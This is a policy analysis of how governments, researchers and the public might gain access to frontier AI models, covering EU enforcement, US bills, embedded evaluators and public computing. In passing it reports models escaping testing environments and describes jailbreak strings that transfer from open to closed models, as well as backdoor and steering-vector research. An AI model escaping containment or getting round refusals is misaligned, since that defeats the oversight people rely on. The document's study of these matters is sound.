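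*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore used its power to demand information, but not yet its power to demand access to a model.

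Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the two incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both breaches happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the law covers models that escape from a testing environment. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

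The text of the Act offers some support to both sides. The exemption is broad, and its exception for "testing in real world conditions" seems to mean planned trials, not an agent that escapes by accident. But Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "development", as well as from sale and use. This wording helps the Commission if the Act already covers the model, but much less if the company has never put the model on the market.

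The answer will affect access as well as fines. If the exemption covers all work on unreleased models, the Commission could demand the weights of a model released last spring but not those of the unreleased model that the company's engineers are using today.

### The three American bills

No American law gives the federal government a comparable right. Three proposals before Congress would create one, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

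| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | It could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | No advanced model could go on release without approval |
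| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |

The SAFE AI Act would give officials the most direct access. Government evaluators would test models before companies deployed them internally, as well as before public release. A developer could not then let its own staff use a new model for months before the government tested it. The EU's research exemption may leave this period of internal use uncovered. The draft act would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep a given amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

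Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need something like a licence for each advanced model. But private organisations would do the testing, as they would under the revised FRONTIER Act, so government officials would still see much of the evidence second-hand. Khan questions the need for a private testing industry when there are only about five frontier developers. Such an industry would have to start from scratch, and she thinks government testers could be faster and more independent.

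*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, announced the original FRONTIER Act in July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. That version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients. The revised bill would no longer override stronger state laws, and Obernolte, a Republican, is not formally a sponsor. Only the SAFE AI Act now has supporters in both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican supporter.

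None of the three is likely to give officials access soon. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, three times as long as Anthropic took to widen access to Mythos, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The current Congress also ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

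### Evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act and Amodei's November essay both propose putting evaluators inside companies, and the EU is considering it too. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, a notice of 27 November for a workshop in January 2027, defines embedded evaluation as giving qualified outsiders extended, employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents. An evaluator who stays for months could notice that a company had turned off its monitoring during a training run, or that hundreds of employees were using a model before testing was finished. Someone who visited for one week before launch would probably miss both.

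American banking provides a precedent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, assigns teams of examiners to the largest banks year-round. Federal law allows examiners to look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The banks pay for this supervision through fees. Senior examiners who leave must wait a year before working for a bank they oversaw, so that they have less reason to go easy on a future employer.

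Bank supervision also shows that supervisors can see a problem without getting it fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision and found that its staff had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank correct them quickly enough. AI evaluators would have a harder job in one respect. Bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, but Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure the risk that people lose control of an AI system, or how far AI has begun to improve itself.

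The source of an evaluator's authority also matters. Anthropic invited its embedded evaluators and can presumably end the arrangement. A government examiner with a statutory right of entry would stay even if the company objected. The EU's power falls between these two, since it can demand the access an employee has, but only for a particular evaluation with a stated purpose.

The AI Office has not settled how embedded evaluation should work. It is asking experts who should assess the evaluators, how to resolve disputes over what they may examine, and on what grounds a developer could delay or redact parts of a report. It has also raised the possibility of rotating evaluators and making them wait before they take another job, much as bank supervisors do. The right to publish may be the hardest question. If the developer controls every redaction, the public will learn little from the evaluator's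 greater access.

### Where a legal right could fail

A legal right of access is of little use to an agency without staff who can exercise it. In the spring of 2026, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to the news agency Agence Europe. Those 40 must oversee all the frontier developers that sell in Europe, and demanding a model's weights is pointless unless some of them know how to use the weights. Outside experts can help, but the office's own staff still have to choose the questions and judge the answers. CAISI is also small, and in November it had no permanent leader.

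The effect of a staff shortage depends on how a law is written. OpenAI's June proposal included a mandatory evaluation by CAISI, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Khan concludes that such a requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, a shortage could instead delay releases, and with them access for everyone outside the company. Legislators can choose which problem to risk, but only money and hiring would avoid both. Charging the supervised firms, as bank regulators do, may be the most realistic source of money, given what frontier developers earn.

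Another danger is regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its evaluation methods with the developers it evaluates. Khan warns that an agency free to revise its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, usually a frontier developer. She notes that American administrative law offers some protection, because an agency normally has to consult the public and give its reasons when it changes binding rules. Voluntary agreements have no such procedure, so capture is at least as great a risk without a mandate.

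RUSI is more worried about the reverse, that governments will shape what companies sell. A developer that gives officials early access may gain an advantage in winning government contracts, which makes the next request harder to refuse. The two dangers can also reinforce each other, because an agency may hesitate to fail a model that the armed forces already depend on, and the developer will know of this reluctance.

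Developers are also reluctant to open up to a body that can fine them, and RUSI reports this reluctance towards the AI Office. If an engineer notices that a model nearly escaped during a test, telling CAISI today might lead to useful advice, while telling the AI Office might lead to an investigation and a fine of hundreds of millions of euros. The company's lawyers would therefore want to review any message to the AI Office first. A law can force a company to hand over weights and records, but it can less easily force staff to explain which records are important.

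One remedy would be to separate the testers from the enforcers. A technical institute could test models and receive confidential reports of near misses, while a different body imposed penalties. UK AISI works somewhat like this, since it can't fine anyone, but it has no right to insist on access. A statute could give such an institute the right of access without the power to punish. The statute would have to say when the institute must pass on what it finds, and a strict rule would bring back much of the reluctance. It is too early to tell how serious the problem is in practice. The replies to the Commission's October requests will be the first evidence of whether the threat of a fine gets regulators better information than goodwill did.

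### Inspecting a model and using one

All of these powers concern inspection. Article 92 lets officials test how well a model finds software flaws, but it gives them no right to run the model on the EU's own networks and fix what it finds. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had the chance to use Mythos because Anthropic offered it, as Agence Europe reported, not because any law required it. Nothing in Hashim and colleagues' account of the three American bills suggests that the bills would give agencies, soldiers or scientists a right to use a model either.

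A right to inspect a model and a right to use it need different justifications. A government can claim a right to inspect because a model might harm its citizens, even if no ministry wants to buy it. A claim to use the model rests on the government's own needs and is closer to a compulsory purchase. A right of use could also burden the developer more. An evaluation might occupy a few dozen specialists for several weeks, but if a whole civil service or army had a right to use the model, the developer would have to reserve computing capacity for many thousands of people. A law would also have to settle the price, the permitted tasks and who pays for any damage.

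A stronger right to inspect can leave fewer people able to use a model. A regulator that blocks a release keeps the model from universities and other public bodies as well as from criminals. A right to inspect also doesn't help customers when a developer leaves a market or another government cuts off supply. European Commission officials could be entitled to inspect a model's weights even if European hospitals had no right to buy an account.

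## The case for a legal right of access for independent researchers

A regulator's right to inspect a model doesn't give access to a university group or non-profit evaluator that wants to check the regulator's conclusions. Supporters of a separate right for independent researchers argue that outsiders must be able to check governments as well as companies, and can't do so reliably if the body they are checking can withdraw their access. A research group that expects to need a developer's next model has a reason to soften its report on the current one, even if nobody at the company threatens it.

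Social media companies have shown how quickly voluntary access can end. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data feed for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, the following year. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) points out that researchers lost this data while demand for independent evidence about the platforms was growing. In most places, an AI developer could also withdraw an evaluator's access at any time.

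Governments have their own reasons to keep quiet about what a model can do. RUSI observes that official testing bodies on both sides of the Atlantic have shifted their focus from "safety" towards "security". An agency that finds a new way for a model to break into computers may prefer to save it for its own spies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress. In its *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that a few company leaders and White House officials will decide alone whether the most powerful systems are safe, and that they will hesitate to consult many outside experts because each one might leak. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress, though the Soviet Union found out about it.

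The proposed remedies range from legal protection for people who test public models to a rule requiring developers to give everyone access to the models their own staff use.

### Protection for good-faith testing

The smallest legal change would protect how researchers use the access they can already buy, without giving them more. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid bypassing safeguards, which many safety tests require. A tester who publishes a jailbreak can lose their account and, in the United States, might face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising on its platform, and said it was protecting users' privacy.

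In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two "safe harbours" for people who test AI models. The legal one would commit a developer not to sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for reporting flaws. The technical one would commit it not to close such researchers' accounts, and universities or another independent body could help decide who qualified. The proposal asked companies to make these commitments voluntarily, but a statute could impose them. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the federal hacking law, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing. It is also better suited to research on software flaws than to research on problems such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice.

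A law could define good faith by conduct, so that an amateur would have the same protection as a professor. It might require testers to report a serious flaw to the developer first and keep any dangerous output to themselves. Someone who got a model to explain how to make a nerve agent and then posted the answer would not be protected, whoever employed them. The law would probably have to let developers suspend a suspicious account at once, but give the tester a quick appeal. This would cost little, and much of the best work on jailbreaks needs no more than this protection. But it wouldn't let anyone examine a model's internals or test a model that the developer had not released.

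### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a way for outsiders to study the internal workings of a frontier model without being given the model itself. All four work at Martian, an AI company. Any developer that released a frontier model would also have to publish a smaller, related model, which they call an analog model. The analog would have a similar architecture and the same training data and objectives, and would then learn from the large model's outputs. It would have between 0.5 and 5 per cent as many parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. A trillion-parameter model would therefore need an analog with 5 billion to 50 billion parameters, and the smaller analogs would run on a single good graphics card.

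The developer would have one to three months after the main release to publish the analog's weights, its training scripts and a general description of the data. Anyone could download it under an open-source licence, so no one would have to decide who counts as a researcher. A regulator could fine a developer that failed to comply, publicise the failure or suspend its future releases. The scheme would be voluntary in its first year. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest enforcing it in the United States through the Export Control Reform Act. This is an odd choice, because that law is meant to restrict exports, and a duty to publish would probably need a new statute.

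They put the direct cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, mostly for 5,700 hours of training on graphics chips. That looks much too low if the analog must see all the data that the frontier model saw. Meta reported using 1.46 million chip-hours to train a Llama 3.1 model of the same size on about 15 trillion tokens. At $2 an hour, the rate behind Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, that training would cost $2.9 million, about 30 times their estimate. This is still only 0.6 per cent of Grok 4's estimated training cost, so the expense is not a serious objection.

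A more serious one is that findings about a small model may not hold for a large one. The paper's main evidence comes from steering vectors, which are patterns researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Narmeen Oozeer, one of the paper's four authors, and other colleagues found a vector that disabled a backdoor in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. They translated it for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, where the backdoor's success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to below 5 per cent. Andrew Lee and colleagues separately moved vectors from Llama models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion, and got the same effects as vectors made for the larger model.

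These results are encouraging, but the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one. Under the mandate, it would be 20 to 200 times the size and far more capable than any model in these experiments. An analog may also lack some of the most worrying abilities. A model with a few billion parameters would probably fail early in the 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview could carry out, so testers could learn little from it about how the large model behaves during such an attack. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may emerge only at frontier scale and that research on transfer is at an early stage.

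Outsiders would also struggle to find out whether their results carried over to the larger model. Translating a steering vector requires some access to that model's internals, which only the developer would have. A university group that found a promising fix on the smaller analog would have to ask the company to try it on the larger model and report the results honestly.

If findings from an analog carry over to the frontier model, attacks may too. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used small open models to find strings of text that stopped models from refusing requests, and many of these strings also worked on closed models such as GPT-3.5. They suspected that the attack worked especially well on OpenAI's models because one of the small models had learned from ChatGPT's answers. An analog would learn from its frontier model in much the same way. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security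 check before release, but the check can't remove this problem entirely, because an analog too different from the frontier model to help attackers would also be less useful to researchers.

Analogs would probably be most useful for studying how training shapes a model. For example, researchers could change one step of the training scripts and see whether the analog became more likely to flatter its users. Even this might require more than the mandate offers. *Who gets to understand AI*, from Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models in full, argues that outsiders need the training data itself and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The mandate would require developers to give only a general description of the data.

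### Vetted access under the Digital Services Act

Researchers who need the frontier model itself could study it where it is, an idea known as structured access that predates ChatGPT. In 2022 Toby Shevlane, who worked on AI governance, argued in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that developers would do better to let people use a model through an interface that limits and records what they do than to publish its weights or keep it secret. One early commenter worried that monitoring would take a lot of labour and that users would hide forbidden aims.

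Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what kinds of access researchers need, so that each project could be given the least access sufficient for its work. A study of bias might need only a model's outputs, while a study of hidden knowledge would need the model's activations. Kembery (2024), in *Position Paper*, called on companies, evaluators, governments and international bodies to agree on access rules based on evidence. None of this work gave researchers a right of access, and developers still decided whom to admit.

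The European Union has created such a right for a related industry. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with researchers who study systemic risks, such as illegal content, threats to elections or harm to children. Under paragraph 12, researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public. *Researchers’ access to data, pursuant to Article 40*, a guide from the Romanian regulator ANCOM, says that both academics and people at non-profit organisations can use this option. Both groups must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data.

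Paragraph 4 covers data that the public cannot see, such as a platform's records of how it tested a new feature on its users. Applicants must belong to a university or another non-profit research organisation, inside or outside the EU. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, usually Ireland, vets them and sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to object that it does not hold the data, or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator rules on the objection. The platform can therefore dispute what it must share, but it can't choose the researchers. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). That is twice the maximum for developers under the AI Act.

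The Digital Services Act's procedure for requesting non-public data opened in October 2025. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 and none had received any data. Regulators still had not approved a single request in mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Regulators question applicants over several rounds. Applicants must also write plans for managing and protecting the data, meet an international security standard, and apply separately for each platform. They often have to guess what to ask for because platforms publish only superficial catalogues of their data.

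The duty to share public data has had more effect. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted such data. Platforms and researchers still disagree about what counts as public, and the law doesn't define "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies exploit this gap by offering only anonymised totals and ready-made datasets.

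Article 40 has just begun to reach AI. Peers reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. Designated services have four months to comply, so OpenAI's duties to researchers start only in December. A vetted researcher might then ask for records of how often ChatGPT gives voters wrong information. Whether the researcher could demand the model's activations, or a version without safeguards, is much less clear, because OpenAI could argue that these are parts of a product, not data. The designation also covers only ChatGPT, not Claude or other models.

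A law written for frontier models could avoid some of these problems by listing what researchers may request, such as fine-tuning or raw chains of thought. It would also need much shorter deadlines. A year-old social media dataset is still useful for studying last year's election, but a model that was the best in the world when a researcher applied in October 2025 would be close to leaving the frontier after a year's wait. One remedy would be to vet researchers and their laboratories once, then let them study each new model as it appears.

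Eligibility would be harder to settle. The requirement to be independent of commercial interests is sensible, but METR and similar groups work closely with the companies they evaluate, and a strict regulator might count free model credits against their independence. The requirement to belong to a research organisation would exclude the freelance testers who find many jailbreaks. But a law that admitted anyone with a plausible project would also admit people working for rival developers.

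### Access parity for vetted outsiders

Article 40 and the analog mandate are about studying systems, while *Model access for third-parties* is mainly about using them. Cleo Nardo published it on the online forum LessWrong at the start of July 2026, followed by a sequel that, according to its title, has no great ideas for securing such access. In *Third-party model access*, Nardo (2026) uses the term "model access parity" for a small gap in access between outsiders and staff. The gap is small enough if outsiders would gain less from getting the staff's models than from working 20 per cent faster with the ones they have.

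The case for parity depends on the AI Futures Project's forecast. The table gives the figures for three dates. A speed of 2 means AI makes someone twice as fast at software research, and the gap is the insiders' speed divided by the outsiders'. The outsiders' speeds for June 2028 are Nardo's guesses.

| Date | Insiders' speed | Speed three months behind | Gap | Speed six months behind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
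| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 20 | 9 | 189 |

In February 2029, an outside group three months behind would need about nine people to match one insider. This gap depends almost entirely on the assumed acceleration. If the speed doubles every d months, a three-month delay produces a gap of 2^(3/d), so a ninefold gap requires d to be just under one month. The gap would be 1.4 if the speed doubled every six months, and 1.19, which already counts as parity, if it doubled every year. Nobody can yet say whether a three-month delay would be disastrous for outside researchers or barely noticeable.

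The gap also shrinks if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a tenth of an evaluator's time goes to tasks that a better model can't accelerate, such as interviewing staff or waiting for permission. An insider with the 84-fold model would finish the whole job 1/(0.1 + 0.9/84), or about 9, times faster. An outsider with the ninefold model would be 5 times faster, so the gap would fall from 9.3 to 1.8. If such tasks took up half the time, the gap would be only 1.1. The forecast is therefore most relevant to outsiders whose work is almost all programming and experiments, such as people who build tools for monitoring AI systems.

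A second argument for parity doesn't depend on such high numbers. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* expected most good safety researchers to be outside the leading company when their work matters most. Only one company can be in the lead, and it may restrict its best model to a small group of its own staff. Even someone who now works on safety at a top developer could then be without access to that model.

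Nardo's deliberately broad list of outsiders includes evaluators, academic laboratories, forecasters, grantmakers, builders of cyber defences and perhaps some government bodies, but leaves out rival developers and the general public. These groups are all trying to make the future go well, but no court could apply that as a test. If developers apply it themselves, they can favour groups that are useful to them or unlikely to embarrass them. Good security doesn't guarantee outsiders access either. Nardo notes in the comments that Anthropic chose Glasswing's members because they ran critical software, so an AI safety group with perfect security would still have been left out.

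Parity has no draft rule or penalty, unlike the analog mandate. The nearest thing to a legal basis for it may be the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for evaluators to have enough resources, including compute and engineering support. A regulator could read this as requiring a developer to let evaluators use its best model as an assistant while they test that model. That would help only a few evaluators for a few weeks at a time. A wider right would need a list of eligible organisations, kept by someone other than the developers, and a limit on how long developers' staff may use a model before those organisations get it.

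### Equal access for the public

Kokotajlo has proposed a simpler rule that needs no such list. As soon as any employee of a company can use a model, the public must be able to use it too, through an interface, though the company would keep the weights. The rule is meant to stop a company from secretly using AI to build stronger AI, and to let everyone see how fast AI is advancing. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan of July 2026, is milder and, according to a critique of the plan, recommends limiting the gap between internal and public models.

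In April 2026, the rule would have forced Anthropic either to offer Mythos Preview to everyone, including criminals, or to forbid its own staff to use it, because its safeguards were not yet good enough for a filtered public version. Even with better safeguards, a rule that allowed heavy filters would leave much of the gap in place, since filters already block some legitimate research. Supporters could reply that a company should not use a model internally if it can't make it safe to release. On that view the delay is a benefit, but the rule then mainly slows development, and defenders also have to wait for the model.

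A company could also obey a rule requiring equal public access in name only, by giving the public a weakened model or charging an absurdly high price. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* raises both problems for a narrower scheme, which would require developers to share their internal models with rivals and possibly trusted evaluators. The scheme is meant to make racing less profitable, because a company gains less from a model its competitors can also use. The essay acknowledges that the scheme would probably speed up AI progress at first by helping weaker companies catch up, and equal public access would help them in the same way. To detect a weakened version, a regulator would have to run the same tests on the public and internal models, so equal public access depends on a government right to inspect.

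Kokotajlo's earlier proposal reduces the risk of misuse. In the 2025 essay on secret training, he suggested that companies give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use, so that they could look for flaws and work on making the models safe. He thought this could bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem, but it would also create many more accounts to protect. If one researcher in a thousand leaked a password, unauthorized people could use ten accounts to reach models that the developer had judged too dangerous to sell. Selecting the researchers would also be difficult, because developers could leave out their critics, and if a regulator chose at the pace of Article 40, the researchers would still be waiting when the next model arrived.

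## The case for public computing and openly available models

A researcher with a legal right of access would still be studying a company's model, usually on the company's machines. The public could instead own or rent computing capacity and use it for models that no developer can withdraw. A university could then study those models without relying on a company's goodwill or a regulator's order.

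The economic argument is based on public goods, which many people can use at once and nobody can easily keep to themselves. Scientific knowledge is the usual example. A laboratory that publishes a better way to design drugs earns little from the people who use it, so it can't pay for chips from sales as a company can. Nagar and Eaves (2025) conclude in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that governments should treat compute as an input to public goods and help supply it.

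Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, a newsletter essay from early 2024, adds that company secrecy may keep the public from knowing what developers have learned about controlling their models. It also argues that owning computers is much cheaper in the long run than renting them from firms such as Amazon and Microsoft. Whether owning is cheaper depends on how much the computers are used. At $2 an hour, renting one Nvidia H100 chip for a year costs $17,520. Buying would probably save money for a university that kept its chips running day and night for several years, but not for one that needed them only before conference deadlines.

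### The National AI Research Resource

The main American scheme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy of Stanford conceived the idea of a national research cloud in 2019, according to Stanford HAI's *We Must Pass the Create AI Act* (2023). A federal task force later put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, started with a much smaller pilot in January 2024. It combined time on existing public supercomputers with gifts from companies and non-profits. Nvidia promised $30 million of technology over two years, according to ExecutiveGov (2024). The cloud company Voltage Park gave one million hours on H100 chips, according to NSF. At $2 an hour, that would be worth about $2 million.

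*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply. The project must involve AI, and its members must work in the United States and make the results openly available. They submit a proposal of less than three pages, which at least two reviewers assess. A committee then matches successful projects with machines or services. Applicants should hear within three months and must use what they receive within a year. Those who only want to test their code can get a smaller grant within about two weeks.

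Every organisation that supplies resources to NAIRR, including companies, has a seat on its matching committee. A researcher who plans to expose flaws in a company's model might not want that company to read the proposal. NAIRR lets applicants hide their proposals from private partners only if they request government-funded resources alone.

By September 2026 the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states, according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes some of the projects. One group trained a model to recognise crop pests using 134 million captioned images. Another is developing a model to plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer. A team in Louisiana tested whether an attacker could get AI coding assistants to insert malicious code into programs that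 otherwise looked normal. Such work can take a lot of computing, but it doesn't require training a frontier model.

That month NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the centre, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Its staff will build a single national portal, train users and coordinate the suppliers. But NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) rules out using the award to buy or run the computers researchers work on. The centre will have about $7 million a year for staff and software, and will depend on other agencies, universities and companies for chips. NSF will review its performance after two years.

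NAIRR therefore still relies partly on gifts. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed three of its company-provided cloud services, from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, as "on pause".

The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law. Members of both parties introduced it in July 2023, and the House Science Committee approved it in September 2024, as Axios (2024) reported, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The committee approved a new version 29 to 0 in June 2026, but this will also lapse unless both chambers pass it by early January. According to Roll Call (2026), Representatives Obernolte and Trahan also included NAIRR in their draft AI framework that summer. This tied a popular programme to a dispute over whether to override state AI laws.

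Even if the Act passed, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. In April the White House proposed cutting NSF's budget by nearly 55 per cent, to $4 billion, according to FABBS's *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026). Congress had largely rejected similar cuts the year before, but a laboratory planning a five-year project can't be sure Congress will do so every year.

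### Regional hubs and CalCompute

In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme for up to ten regional AI hubs, each a partnership of universities that can include companies, philanthropists and state governments. *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) offers each hub between $4 million and $12 million over five years for technical staff, training and coordination. The money cannot be spent on computing, data or software, which the partners must pay for themselves. They must also show that they already have the machines or are acquiring them.

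Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that regional partners could together obtain more computing power than any of them, or any federal programme, could alone. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell intend to support participants, according to NSF. They also sell the hardware the hubs will need. The first applications were due on 4 November, so researchers are unlikely to benefit before 2027.

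The hubs may do little for the places that most need them. A state with a rich university and a generous donor can raise the money for a cluster, while a poorer state may be unable to apply. NSF wants each hub to serve smaller colleges, but this helps only colleges in regions that win an award. Hyperdimensional raised a related objection to California's plans in 2024, predicting that a state scheme would favour the state's own researchers and warning that states might bid against one another for scarce chips.

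CalCompute is a proposed public computing cluster in California for researchers and start-ups. It first appeared in an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, the following year, but it only sets up a group to plan the cluster. Nagar and Eaves found no details about the cluster's design in the bill. New York has gone further with Empire AI, through which the state's leading universities share powerful computers.

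### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department already runs some of the world's largest supercomputers. The White House launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect these machines, the department's scientific data and its 17 national laboratories into one platform for AI-assisted research. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Google DeepMind offered scientists at all 17 laboratories early access to some of its research tools.

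Genesis could therefore give more scientists access to both frontier models and public supercomputers than any other American scheme. But the companies joined by choice, and an agreement to collaborate doesn't oblige them to supply their best models. University scientists outside the national laboratories also need access. NSF has joined the mission, and Bruch reports that the NAIRR operations centre is supposed to help provide it.

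Outsiders, including people at companies, can apply for time on the department's supercomputers. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026) lists an award of 1.3 million node-hours on the Aurora supercomputer to Anouar Benali of Qubit Pharmaceuticals, for building AI models to help find drugs that target RNA. Each of Aurora's nodes has six graphics chips, so the award equals 7.8 million chip-hours. This is a very large grant for one scientific project, but only about 3 per cent of the 246 million chip-hours that Epoch AI estimated for training Grok 4.

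### Europe's AI factories

The European Union shares supercomputers among its members through its EuroHPC programme, which has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Academics and public bodies can apply to use the machines for free, as can companies that publish their results. In late 2024 the EU began adding "AI factories", which combine AI supercomputers with support for local firms and researchers. Nagar and Eaves reported plans for 15 factories and nine new supercomputers by 2026, which would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity.

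The EU's AI factories are meant to help start-ups and manufacturers as well as scientists. Helping companies is harder to justify as a public good, since a start-up can keep its results secret and sell them. EU officials might reply that Europe has too little private computing capacity for its start-ups to rely on. But when the machines are fully booked, giving time to start-ups leaves less for universities.

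### The evaluation of Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain has published the most detailed recent evidence on what public computing achieves. Its AI Research Resource began with £250 million and two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. In November 2026 the government released an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics of how the programme was set up and how it ran in its first phase. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises the findings.

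Universities used the machines most, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. The evaluators called the speed of the set-up "remarkable", since government infrastructure usually takes many years. The vast majority of users surveyed said the benefits outweighed the time and resources needed to get access, and about two-fifths said access had led to innovations, products or services. The evaluation also found that the staff who ran the machines had gained skills, and that universities and companies could work together more easily.

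The evidence for these benefits comes largely from users, who had received free computing and had good reason to want more. A survey of users leaves out failed applicants and people who never applied, and it cannot show what users would have done without the free computing. A team that credits Isambard-AI with a new product might have rented chips and finished a month later, or it might have given up. The number of projects is firmer evidence, but it shows demand rather than scientific value.

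A companion report puts the return on Britain's public spending on AI computing at £6 for every £1. That figure must rest heavily on projections, because the Isambard-AI supercomputer opened fully only in 2025.

The two machines had enough capacity to meet demand during the period the evaluators studied. But the evaluators saw early signs that demand was reaching the system's limits, particularly as Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, began giving computing time to start-ups. Both machines also fell in the world rankings in the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI from 11th to 15th and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. The government has promised more than £1 billion to help make the programme 20 times larger by 2030.

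Even that may not be enough. In a separate government-commissioned report, the consultancy Technopolis forecasts that British demand for AI computing will grow about thirtyfold by 2031, from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion. It also estimates that national programmes meet around 15 per cent of current demand. That share is hard to reconcile with its demand estimate, because Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips of roughly H100 class could supply at most 48 million hours a year, less than 0.2 per cent of current demand as Technopolis estimates it. The 15 per cent may refer to something else, such as the share of users. The forecast is therefore better evidence of fast-growing demand than of how much capacity Britain needs.

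### Public machines and a developer's cluster

The gap in computing power between universities and companies was already large in early 2024. Stanford had several hundred H100s, according to Hyperdimensional, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of the year. The table shows how long various machines would need to supply the 246 million chip-hours estimated for Grok 4, if they did nothing else and never broke down.

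| Machine or programme | Chips | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| H100-class chips on NAIRR's list, January 2026 | 1,360 | 21 years |
| All of NAIRR, as Nagar and Eaves estimated in 2025 | about 5,000 H100 equivalents | 5.6 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 5.2 years |
| xAI's Colossus, which trained Grok 4 | about 200,000 | 51 days |

Hundreds of teams share the public machines, so no project could have one to itself for years. The comparison also leaves out the experiments before the final training run.

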